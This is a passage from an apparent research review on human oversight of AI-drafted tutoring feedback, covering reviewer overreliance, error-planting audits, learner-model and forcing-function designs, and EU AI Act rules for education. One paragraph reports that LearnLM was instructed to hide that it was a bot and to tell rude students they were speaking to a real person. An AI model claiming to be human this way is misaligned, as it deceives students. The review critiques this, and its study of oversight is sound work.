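Tutors are therefore known to have caught five factual errors. Someone would have to check the other 2,691 drafts to find out how many they missed. The total number of errors could still be very low. If tutors caught only half of them, they missed about five, and 99.7% of the drafts had no factual errors.

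### FeedbackWriter: an empty comment box

The third system, FeedbackWriter, made accepting a suggestion slightly harder than doing nothing. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested it with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*.

For each of about 35 marking criteria, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in a student's essay, judged whether the essay met the criterion, and drafted a comment. The assistant could also see a comment that instructors had used in earlier years. The final comment boxes and scores started empty, so the student received only what the assistant inserted or wrote. Each assistant used the tool for one of the course's two assignments and a version without AI for the other.

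About 51% of the comments that assistants sent began as AI suggestions, 22% came from the instructors' old comments, and the assistants wrote the remaining quarter or so themselves. They edited 806 of the comments they inserted, or about 18%. Some edits fixed a weakness in the draft. For example, one student had called two milks "substitutes" when the criterion required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's general question could have left the student thinking the answer was already complete, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

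Assistants with the tool also gave more feedback. On first drafts, they averaged 10.5 comments on the first assignment and 15.1 on the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without AI. They spent about as long on each essay as assistants without the tool.

Students who got this feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on their revisions (d = 0.50, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile). But they did no better on a test of the same economics material soon afterwards. Lu and colleagues think one revision gave students too little practice. Their analysis adjusts for revision quality, which could hide some learning that came from revising well, but probably not much, because in their model 5 extra points on a revision went with less than half a point more on the test.

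The improvement in revisions is also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o scored them with the same procedure the tool used to judge essays. If the AI misread a criterion, students who followed its comments could have earned points for satisfying the misreading. A human expert checked 60 essays and agreed with 84.6% of the scorer's judgements, so the scores mostly matched how a person would judge the essays.

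#### A glimpse of overreliance

The expert's check also gives a rough estimate of how many AI errors the assistants missed. The expert disagreed with 15.4% of the AI's judgements, but the assistants overruled only 11.3%. If the expert was right, the assistants left about 4 wrong judgements in every 100, or about a quarter of the AI's errors, and more if some of their changes were mistakes.

I distrust this comparison a little because the expert read only a sample of essays from both halves of the trial, and careful people can disagree about borderline cases.

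The assistants themselves varied a good deal in how they scored essays without AI.

In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgement before looking at the AI's, and they knew which errors they were likely to miss. When the AI wrongly marked a criterion as missing, they could find the relevant passage and overrule it, but they had no reason to look again when it wrongly marked one as met. As one put it, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." Programming students likewise had no reason to recheck wrong answers that a grader had accepted.

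### What does a high approval rate show?

In a trial of LearnLM, human tutors made no major revisions to over three-quarters of its messages. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), a review of AI tutors, reports that these messages "did not need major revision", but how well the trial supports that claim depends on how carefully the tutors read them.

Good drafts and inattentive review can produce the same approval rate. Two tutors might each send 75 of 100 drafts unchanged. The first received 75 good drafts and fixed the 25 poor ones. The second received 50 good drafts and 50 poor ones, but fixed only 25 of the poor ones and sent the other 25 to students.

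The FeedbackWriter logs contain an example of this ambiguity. Assistants overruled the AI between four and five times per essay on the first assignment, but less than once per essay on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer marking criteria, which is plausible because they had rewritten the criteria to make them easier for the AI to apply. But a different group of assistants used the tool the second time, and they may have been less careful. We can't tell from the number of changes which explanation is right.

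There is good evidence that AI teaching can be as effective as human teaching. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, gained equally from AI tutors using text chat and human tutors on live video calls. If LearnLM's drafts were of similar quality, a careful tutor could reasonably have approved most of them.

There is also evidence that experts miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

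The table shows what would happen if a tutor reviewed 1,000 drafts with the same rates of catching errors and raising false alarms:

| Drafts that are wrong | Drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 897 | 6 |
| 50 | 883 | 28 |
| 150 | 849 | 84 |

From the first row to the last, the approval rate falls only from about 90% to 85%, while the number of wrong drafts that reach students rises from 6 to 84. A school that monitored only the approval rate would hardly notice this increase in errors.

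#### Planting errors in the drafts

A school could test how well its tutors review drafts by having the software plant errors in a few of them and record how many each tutor catches. A tutor who catches 20 of 40 planted errors is probably missing about half of the real ones too. If that tutor corrected five real errors, about five more probably got through. The software would have to block any planted error the tutor approved before it reached a student.

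The accuracy of the estimate depends on which errors are planted. A wrong number is easier to spot than a plausible but mistaken account of what the student misunderstood, so a test that planted only wrong numbers would make tutors look more careful than they are.

Counting edits is a poor substitute for this test, because teachers edit drafts for many reasons. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) found that teachers usually shortened AI feedback while leaving its meaning mostly unchanged. In the Eedi trial, 17.7% of the edits changed ten characters or fewer, often to remove an emoji. A tutor could therefore edit every draft without catching any mistakes in the maths.

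Even a tutor who catches every planted error might add little if the drafts contain hardly any real ones. To measure the value of review, a study would have to compare reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones. Lu and colleagues cite two studies of middle-school maths in which students did better with human and AI tutoring together than with AI alone. But a human tutor can also encourage students and keep them working, so the benefit may not have come from checking what the AI wrote.

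### Staying alert when errors are rare

Better drafts contain fewer errors, which makes each error harder for a reviewer to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes the well-documented finding that people watching for signals miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer.

The five known errors in the Eedi trial amount to about one in 720 drafts. The average tutor reviewed about 210 drafts, and at least 12 of the 17 tutors never corrected a factual error in the seven weeks. The tutors therefore had little reason, from their own experience, to keep checking the maths.

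The tutors had other reasons to read the drafts, since they thought about one in four needed some change. This may have helped them notice the occasional factual error. If a later model learned to let students leave at the right moment, tutors would have less to fix and might read less closely. The trial didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a reviewer who works well with one model will work equally well with a better one.

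*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents outside teaching, suggests that attention can fade very quickly. Some of the agents' work contained silent defects, with no obvious sign of error. Participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. People who missed a defect were often highly confident in the work. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. But a tutor who reviews AI drafts will usually see many good ones in a row, so even a much weaker effect could matter.

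Workload also affects how carefully tutors can review AI drafts. After the Eedi trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors took on new students every minute until they couldn't cope. Tutors managed 3.5 conversations at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it. The researchers' figures imply about 87 seconds of a tutor's time per supervised session, or 11 seconds for each of its roughly eight turns. That is enough to read a one-line message and check simple arithmetic, but it leaves little time to think of a better question. The estimated saving was 13.6% per session. To save much more, a company would have to give tutors less time for each draft or let some drafts go unreviewed.

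It may also help if reviewers can see that their work changes something. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who spent a semester overseeing an AI assistant in a university statistics course. They read logs of its conversations with students and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback first, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. An advantage of approving messages in advance is that a tutor's correction reaches the student immediately.

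### Do teachers learn from the drafts they review?

Three of the five Eedi tutors the researchers interviewed said supervising LearnLM had improved their own teaching. One had previously tried to identify each student's misconception alone, but LearnLM's drafts prompted the tutor to ask students what had made them choose their answer. A second compared reading the drafts to watching another teacher. Tutors could plausibly learn this way, because they see a good question just when a student needs one.

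But tutors tend to think they are improving with or without AI suggestions. At the end of the Tutor CoPilot trial, the researchers asked tutors how effective they were at helping students fix mistakes compared with three months earlier. A score of 4 meant "slightly more effective" and 5 "a lot more effective". Tutors who never had the tool averaged 4.6, and access to it made no significant difference. It also didn't change how confident tutors were at recognizing students' mistakes.

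To find out what tutors have learned, researchers need to observe them without the tool. Wang and colleagues leave this for future work. The Eedi tutors taught some sessions alone, but all of them also supervised LearnLM during the trial, so the trial had no tutors who never saw its drafts. If the tutors learned from the drafts and used ideas from them in their own sessions, the trial would have underestimated LearnLM's advantage.

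FeedbackWriter came closest to testing whether reviewing AI drafts affects how well assistants comment alone, because half of the assistants lost the AI after the first assignment. Several wanted to keep using its strategies but said they didn't have time. Their comments on the second assignment were weaker than those of assistants who had the AI, so reviewing drafts for one assignment didn't teach them to do as well alone. It's unclear whether they had become better or worse than before, because every assistant who worked without AI on the second assignment had already used it on the first.

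Giving tutors feedback on their own teaching, instead of drafts, can also help them improve. In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), an experiment with 899 tutors, those who got automated feedback drew out learners' ideas 1.41 more times per hour, an increase of 8%. These tutors had to find their own words, so the change was in what they did themselves. The habit might not last after the feedback stops.

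Tutors could also lose skills by reviewing drafts. A tutor has to work out what the student has misunderstood to write a reply, but can approve one without doing so. Student reviewers who lost their AI prompts wrote worse reviews than those who kept them, and tutors might have similar trouble. The risk is probably greatest for beginners. The weakest tutors seemed to gain most from Tutor CoPilot, but they also have the most to learn from practice. A good test would give drafts to a random half of new tutors for a term, then have both halves teach without drafts for several weeks.

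### What do students and teachers think?

Teachers in ordinary classrooms can be much less satisfied than the Eedi tutors were. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 19 teachers in Washington State tried an AI grading platform. Of the 13 who returned surveys, 57% found the written feedback clear and actionable, while 42% did not find it useful, including 18% who called it incorrect or misleading. The teachers trusted the platform's scores even less. It marked some students out of 20 on one teacher's 10-point assignment.

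These teachers saw the written comments as a useful first draft and wanted to decide the marks themselves. An English teacher reported that students were confused when very positive feedback came with a low score, and that they asked whether the grade was accurate. A teacher who has approved such a grade needs to be able to answer them, which is difficult without having read the work.

Students also want teachers to have the final say, but some doubt that this is enough. Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, asked university students to complete stories about classrooms where AI monitors students and advises their teachers. A common theme in the 65 stories was that teachers should be able to overrule the AI. But some students feared what one called a "verdict before trial", where the AI's predictions would shape a teacher's opinion before the teacher had assessed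 the student.

In one story, a professor who has already decided not to raise a student's mark feels more justified after an AI report supports the decision. In another, a professor has relied on the system for so long that he no longer knows his students well. The participants were imagining a future classroom with more surveillance than any of the three trials involved, so their stories show what students worry about but not how often these things happen. Some participants also saw benefits, such as an AI that could stop teachers from playing favourites.

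The trials provide little evidence about students' views of approved drafts. Tutor CoPilot didn't change students' ratings of their tutors or of how much the tutors cared. But the ratings were already high, at about 4.7 out of 5 for the tutors and 4.2 to 4.3 for how much they cared, and students often had a different tutor each time. Only 27 students answered the Eedi survey, which compared tutoring with hints rather than LearnLM with human tutors. Lu and colleagues didn't survey students, who knew that their assistants used AI but not which comments it had suggested.

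The Eedi students had also heard that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages. LearnLM had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot, along with a sample reply for rude students: "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" A tutor reviewed every message before it went out in the trial, but the reply would be false if the platform dropped the review and kept the instructions.

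## What designs let students and teachers judge first and correct the system?

A teacher who edits an AI-drafted comment fixes that comment, but the software may keep the mistaken estimate of the student that led to it. Some designs address this by letting people inspect and change what a system stores about them. The teacher has also usually read the draft before forming an opinion, so other designs make people think before they see or accept a suggestion. The second approach has better experimental support, though the results conflict and few of the experiments involved teachers.

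### Opening the learner model

An open learner model shows students the system's estimate of what they know. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (Lane, 2026) traces much of this work to Susan Bull and Judy Kay, who spent decades on ways for students to inspect, challenge and negotiate such estimates. The designs differ mainly in who decides the final estimate. Students can change an *editable* model directly. To change a *persuadable* model, they have to convince the system, usually by answering more questions. With a *negotiated* model, the student and the system each give an estimate and their reasons, then try to agree.

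Suppose the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 uses a program with a persuadable model. Like many tutoring systems, it stores the probability that the student has each skill and updates it after every answer. It starts at 50% for adding fractions. It assumes that students who have the skill still slip 10% of the time, and that students who lack it get the right answer 10% of the time. After the 2/5, the estimate becomes:

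$$P(\text{has the skill} \mid \text{wrong answer}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

The student opens the model, sees 10%, and objects that they were adding test scores. Another bare sum wouldn't settle this, so the program asks how much water is in a jug after someone pours in half a litre and then a third of a litre. The student answers 5/6. The revised estimate depends on whether the program still counts the 2/5 as a wrong answer:

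| | Program still counts the 2/5 | Program drops the 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sum | 50% | 50% |
| After the student writes 2/5 | 10% | 10% |
| After the student's challenge | 10% | 50% |
| After 5/6 on the jug question | 50% | 90% |
| After a second right answer | 90% | 99% |

Dropping the 2/5 makes sense if the student was thinking of test scores, because then the answer is weak evidence of whether they can add amounts. But a program that dropped wrong answers on request would add 40 points for any excuse. A sensible compromise is to wait for the jug question before deciding. If the student writes 2/5 again, the excuse looks weak, and the estimate falls to about 1%.

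Wang and Huang (2025), in *MetaCQ*, describe a textbook platform that works roughly as follows. Every chapter starts as "Not Qualified". Students take a practice test with ChatGPT, then download the conversation and upload it to update their level. They can ask to redo the test for a new assessment, but they can't edit the level themselves. A student could change the conversation before uploading it, unless the platform checks it.

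Editable models are easier to abuse. If the fractions student changes 10% to 90%, two wrong answers bring the estimate back to 10%, and the only harm is a couple of exercises that were too hard. But if the program stops giving questions on a skill once the estimate passes 95%, a student who enters 99% will get no more fraction questions, so no wrong answers will correct the estimate. Students should therefore have to pass a test before an edit can end their practice.

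### Explanations with a control attached

In *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues, 2025), students had more limited control. They couldn't change their mastery level, but if they thought the platform had misjudged them, they could move a slider to make the next set of exercises easier or harder.

The researchers developed the design through four small studies with students, teachers and other education specialists. Early versions had two explanations. The "why" explanation showed every exercise as a dot and highlighted the recommended ones, which were close to the student's level. The "what if" explanation showed the level the student would reach by solving the exercises correctly.

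Students found the dots confusing, and one thought they represented other students. Teachers and specialists doubted that students needed to know why the platform had chosen an exercise they had to do anyway. They thought the "why" explanation would help teachers more, by letting them monitor students, find faulty exercises, and answer parents' questions. The researchers dropped the "why" explanation from the student version and linked the "what if" explanation to the slider, so that students could see the effect of each setting. In the last round, five of the six students made comments suggesting that the slider made them think about their own level.

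The fractions student could use this slider to ask for harder exercises, but that wouldn't correct the platform's misreading of the 2/5. The slider also showed only what would happen if the student got everything right. Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2025), in *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery*, showed six middle school students worst, usual and best cases for a maths app. Four often chose tasks to avoid losing mastery. One expected to "never select" a skill again if the app predicted a drop.

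The fractions program shows how this could go wrong. When its estimate is 90%, a right answer adds only 9 points, but a wrong answer takes away 40. At 99%, a wrong answer takes away only 9. A student who hates losing points therefore has a reason to stop practising a skill just before mastering it and go back to one they have already mastered, which keeps the program's estimates flattering without any dishonest edits.

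These studies used interviews, group discussions and observation, so they can't show whether the designs improve learning or calibration. Borchers and colleagues do cite earlier research in which students learned more when an open learner model let them help choose their tasks.

#### Correcting the AI's explanations

*Human-in-the-Loop Systems for Adaptive Learning Using Generative AI* (Tarun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that let students rate its replies about programming, using five tags from "Excellent" to "Terrible", and took each tag into account in its next reply. The abstract reports better learning and confidence, but the paper's results are scores that a GPT model gave the replies.

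Even on these scores, replies based on the tags and an initial questionnaire about the student did worse than replies based on the questionnaire alone, both for how well they suited the student (4.55 against 5.43 out of 10) and for correctness (8.65 against 9.81). Students used only 19 tags in about 200 turns, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of frequent feedback.

The tags also gave the system very little information. If the fractions student labelled the whole-number diagnosis "Poor", the tag would show that something was wrong, but not that the student had been thinking of test scores. A box for the student's own explanation would be more useful.

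### How much choice helps students learn?

More control isn't always better for learning. Lane describes an educational game experiment by Taub and colleagues in which students with moderate agency stayed interested and learned more than students with none or a great deal.

In Borchers and colleagues' app, the app chose every problem under full AI control, and students chose every problem under full learner control. Under shared control, students chose a skill and the app found a suitable problem. In the fractions example, the student could decide to work on adding fractions, and the app could choose the jug question.

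The six students strongly preferred having some control, partly because they wanted easier work on bad days. But some also saw the risk, and one wanted the tutor to "force you to do something good" when a student picked sums like 1 + 1. Lane, citing Garvin Brod, similarly argues that agency requires being able to make good decisions as well as being allowed to make them.

A school can't work out from the game result how much choice to offer, because an amount that is moderate for a student who can already judge which fraction sums they need to practise might be far too much for a beginner. A program could start by offering two suitable exercises and add more options as the student's choices improve, but researchers would need to test whether this works better than offering a fixed number.

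### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt people's quick, automatic judgements so that they think more carefully. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, list four versions for AI advice. Here is how each would change what a teacher does with the 2/5:

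| Design | What the teacher does |
|---|---|
| Answer first | Writes down a diagnosis, then sees the system's and can revise their own |
| Delayed advice | Looks at the student's work for 30 seconds before the system's diagnosis appears |
| Advice on request | Sees the system's diagnosis only after asking for it |
| Explanation only | Sees that the student added the tops and the bottoms, but no diagnosis |

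Even if answering first doesn't improve the decision, it leaves a record of what the teacher thought before seeing the draft, so a teacher who later changes their diagnosis can see that they did. Agentialists have another reason to favor this order, since they hold that people know their opinions by making up their own minds.

Judging first also gives people a chance to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people were less willing to suspend judgement when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong and they had money at stake. For the fractions teacher, "I can't tell yet" is the best first diagnosis, because both ways of thinking produce 2/5. Writing this down gives the teacher a reason to ask the student, which the teacher may never think to do after seeing "whole-number error" first.

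The evidence that forcing people to think before they see AI advice improves their decisions is mixed. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, summarized in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), making people wait for advice or ask for it reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall performance compared with ordinary explanations. People accepted wrong advice less often, but presumably also missed some good advice. Le and colleagues describe the same problem among radiologists, who used AI advice less when they judged first, even though the AI was more accurate.

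Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. These people may most need help resisting bad suggestions.

The most effective designs also tend to be the most annoying. A 30-second delay adds 100 minutes to a batch of 200 drafts, and a busy teacher can spend the delay answering email. Asking the teacher to diagnose the draft first at least puts that time to use. A school could save time by asking for a diagnosis on only a random sample of drafts, provided that teachers don't know in advance which ones.

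### Giving a reason for accepting

Another design shows students the suggestion first but requires them to explain why they accept or reject it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at a US university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 produced eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misused theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

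The researchers randomly assigned students to groups. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision:

| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Gap | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

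Students who wrote reasons became much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They accepted fewer flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones, which forcing methods often fail to achieve. In an earlier experiment, tutors followed more wrong labels when they read AI-written reasons. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but having students write the reasons seems more promising than giving them better-written ones.

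Requiring extra clicks barely changed how many people accepted every suggestion. A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did, about the same as the 31% who accepted them all one by one. Designs that only make accepting slightly harder, such as FeedbackWriter's empty comment boxes, may have the same problem.

It's less clear why writing reasons worked. Writing them took longer, and being asked for a reason may have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable" and "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected the fake theory only because it contradicted their argument. Rejecting it was right, but the same reasoning could lead them to reject a real counterargument that would have improved their proposal.

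Students who knew the subject were more likely to spot the fake theory, so written reasons might help them most. The fractions student might accept "multiply the denominators and add the numerators" and give as the reason that it "sounds like the rule". Tao and colleagues couldn't test whether weaker students benefited less, because the activity was anonymous. They also didn't measure whether the students' proposals improved.

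#### What does each caught error cost?

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. At that rate, reviewing 100 suggestions would take about 37 extra minutes. If 50 of them were flawed, a drop in acceptance from 65% to 41% would mean 12 fewer flawed suggestions accepted, at about three extra minutes for each one avoided. If only 10 were flawed, about two fewer would be accepted, at about 15 extra minutes each.

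These figures are rough, and students might behave differently if flaws were rarer. Still, the figures suggest asking students for reasons where a mistake would matter most. A student could accept a corrected comma with one click but have to write a sentence explaining why before adding a new source or changing an argument.

### Self-explanation prompts

A self-explanation prompt asks students to explain their answer or the steps behind it, mainly to help them learn. Ogata, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *EXAIT*, cite a meta-analysis of 64 research reports that found self-explanation useful in many settings. They also note a long-standing doubt about whether students would be better off spending that time on more practice.

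Eason Chen (2026), in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, gave 92 adults who knew algebra but not advanced calculus an hour of calculus practice. One group just solved problems, another chose explanations from a menu, and a third wrote explanations in their own words and got feedback from a language model. The model rated each explanation red, yellow or green and gave a correction after two poor attempts in a row.

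People who wrote explanations completed about 17 problems, compared with 59 for those who just practised, but both groups improved by about the same amount overall (9.3% and 9.4%). Those who wrote explanations did 11.9 percentage points better on questions about whether a problem gave enough information to solve it (p = 0.030). Choosing explanations from a menu had no detectable benefit.

The advantage was clearest when these questions required a written explanation, which the third group had been practising. On multiple-choice versions, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. The group also got AI feedback on its explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explaining from that of the feedback. The experiment didn't measure calibration, although recognizing that a problem can't be solved is a related skill.

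Chen also studied 148 undergraduates who could use an ordinary chatbot or a tool that reviewed a proof only after they had written one. Students who used the chatbot more tended to score lower on exams, but use of the proof tool showed no such link. Struggling students may have used the chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that it did harm. The results also don't show that the proof tool helped.

For the fractions student, a prompt such as "Explain what your 2/5 is a fraction of" could lead the student to notice the problem, and it would give the teacher better evidence than the answer alone. Ogata and colleagues propose a system that would also use such evidence. Students would write out an answer with a stylus, then replay it and mark where they used each piece of knowledge. The software would look for places where the student got stuck, use them to choose later exercises, and explain its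 recommendations. They have studied some parts separately, but the full exchange, in which students' explanations change the system's recommendations, is still a proposal.

### Predicting first, with no help from the AI

Cho (2026), in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, goes further and has the AI give no explanations at all. The agent tests whether physics students understand Newton's laws, in four steps:

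1. The student makes a prediction. For example, is anything pushing a standing passenger forward on a bus that is moving at a steady speed?
2. The student explains the prediction in everyday words.
3. The agent quotes those words and changes one thing about the situation, such as making the floor as slippery as ice.
4. The student keeps or changes the original idea. The agent may ask one or two more questions, but it gives no results until the end of the conversation.

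Cho calls it a "cave" when a student gives a correct answer and then abandons it after such a change. An ordinary quiz would give this student the same mark as one who kept the answer. The distinction could help a teacher find students who understand less than their marks suggest.

The method could also work for fractions. The agent might first ask whether 1/2 + 1/3 is more or less than a half. If the student says less, because the answer is 2/5, the agent could change 1/3 to 1/300. Adding the tops and bottoms now gives 2/302, which is less than 1%. A student who made the whole-number error might be surprised that adding something to a half leaves almost nothing. A student thinking of test scores would find it sensible, since 1 out of 2 on one test and 1 out of 300 on another make 2 out of 302 overall. The teacher would learn more from either reaction than from marking another sum wrong.

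This only works if students can't guess from the agent's replies whether they are right. Cho found this difficult to achieve because language models tend to praise correct answers. Giving the model a list of forbidden phrases produced more praise. It worked better to tell the model that its replies to right and wrong answers must be indistinguishable, and to give it a few permitted openings. None of the 16 replies in a test of this version contained praise.

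No real students have used the agent. Cho tested it in more than 40 simulated conversations with invented students and wrote both the students' characters and the scoring rules. The rules are therefore only a proposal, though there is some evidence that a language model can follow them. Real students might change a correct answer just because the agent keeps questioning them, in which case giving in would be a sign of low confidence rather than weak understanding.

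### Evidence for more than one answer

A system could also help people compare options instead of recommending one. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls this evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the person decides which options to consider and asks to see the evidence for and against each.

Le and colleagues built a version that calculates a *weight of evidence*. It compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if an option were true with how likely it would be if the option were false:

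$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{option is true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{option is false})}$$

A positive weight supports the option, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the fractions student must either have made the whole-number error or have been thinking of test scores. Both would lead to 2/5 equally often, so that answer has a weight of zero. A student thinking of test scores would get the jug question right 80% of the time, and a student with the whole-number error 10% of the time. Using logarithms to base 2, a right answer has a weight of log(0.8/0.1) = 3 in favour of test scores. But last week the student also added the tops and bottoms in a question about pizza, which is four times as likely with the whole-number error:

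| Evidence | Whole-number error | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Got the jug question right | −3 | +3 |
| Added tops and bottoms for pizza | +2 | −2 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

If both diagnoses started out equally likely, a total of +1 makes "test scores" twice as likely as the whole-number error. An ordinary system might report only "test scores", but the table shows the teacher that the evidence conflicts. The teacher can also discount the pizza question if the class was noisy that day.

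The weights leave out how common each diagnosis is. If the whole-number error is four times as common as the test-scores diagnosis among students who write 2/5, it is still twice as likely after all this evidence. A teacher who saw only the weights would pick test scores, the less likely diagnosis.

#### Does it improve decisions?

Le and colleagues tested their version with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model's predictions were wrong for six of the 12 houses:

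| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8 points |
| Evidence for the prediction, but not the prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% | 5 points |
| Evidence for all three prices, no prediction | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22 points |

People who saw evidence for every price followed far fewer wrong predictions, but also slightly fewer right ones. They took no longer than the others. They also had slightly better Brier scores (0.27 versus 0.29), which measure accuracy and calibration together and penalize confident wrong answers most. This is one of the few designs with any evidence of better-calibrated judgements.

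The advantage of showing evidence without a prediction depends on how often the model is wrong. If people kept following right and wrong predictions at these rates, showing evidence alone would help them decide correctly whether to agree with the model more often only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time. If the model were right 90% of the time, people who saw its predictions would decide correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw only the evidence.

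In Kornowicz's own experiment, 375 participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. Those who could open evidence on both sides did no better than people without AI and took about ten seconds longer per decision. Only 63% opened all the evidence every time. The model was right about 75% of the time, close to the break-even point in the house-price experiment, though the tasks differed enough that this may be a coincidence.

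When participants described how they had made their decisions, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, such as age or education, while those who could request evidence from the AI mentioned 1.6. The second group may have relied on the AI's evidence instead of thinking through the details themselves, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

López-Pernas, Oliveira and colleagues recommend the approach for education in *AI, Explainable AI and Evaluative AI*, but they don't report testing it with teachers or students. They expect it to take more mental effort than an ordinary recommendation and point out that it is harder to apply to generative AI, which has endless possible outputs. A system that drafts replies could offer one for each of the most likely diagnoses, but if it left test scores off the list, the teacher would be comparing evidence for the wrong options.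 The list would need a space for the teacher to add a diagnosis and a button to ask the student.

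## When does the law give a right to an explanation or a human decision?

A school can choose to let students question an AI system's output, but students can insist on this only where the law gives them the right. EU law is the most developed, and its rights mainly concern decisions with serious consequences, such as final marks. Students have few specific rights over hints and comments, which they see far more often. The two relevant laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of personal data, including some automated decisions.

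### High-risk systems in education

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 3 of its Annex III, which slides from Media & Learning (2026) quote, lists four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results are "used to steer the learning process"
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can enter
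- watching for cheating and other prohibited behaviour during tests

The second use matters most for suggested responses. Read literally, it seems to cover a maths program that estimates what a student knows and uses the estimate to choose the next exercise. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only systems that contribute to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, would be high-risk. These include systems that set intermediate grades if the grades count towards the final one. Systems used only for formative evaluation, which helps students improve, would not be high-risk. Examples are tutoring systems that give feedback and programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises.

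The narrower reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase about steering the learning process. The guidelines are a draft, and even a final version wouldn't bind the courts, so the status of adaptive tutoring isn't fully settled.

A grading system stays in the high-risk category even if a teacher approves each mark. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and its examples of high-risk systems include those that only propose grades.

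Whether a system is high-risk normally depends on the purpose its provider intended. But under Article 25, anyone who repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A school whose teachers use a general chatbot to decide final marks could therefore take on those duties.

### Exempt tasks

A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk category if it does only one of four minor kinds of task and doesn't materially influence decisions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6* page gives the legal text, and the draft guidelines supply these examples:

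| Exempt task | Example from education |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Averaging grades that a student already has |
| Improving work a person has finished | Checking a teacher's exam for ambiguous questions |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging unusual marking for a person to review |
| Preparing for an assessment | Suggesting questions a teacher could use to assess a student's readiness |

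The European Commission rejects the argument that a drafted mark merely prepares for the teacher's decision, because a system that evaluates a specific case or makes a recommendation on it is already part of the assessment. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. The Commission expects educational systems to do this often.

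Providers decide whether they qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the system. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026) warn in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* that this creates a conflict of interest, because a company saves money by classifying its own product as low-risk.

The exemption also probably doesn't cover an AI second marker that flags large disagreements with the teacher's mark. Under the draft guidelines, an exempt checking tool can only compare a mark with past marking patterns, not propose a new mark.

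### What schools and students can demand

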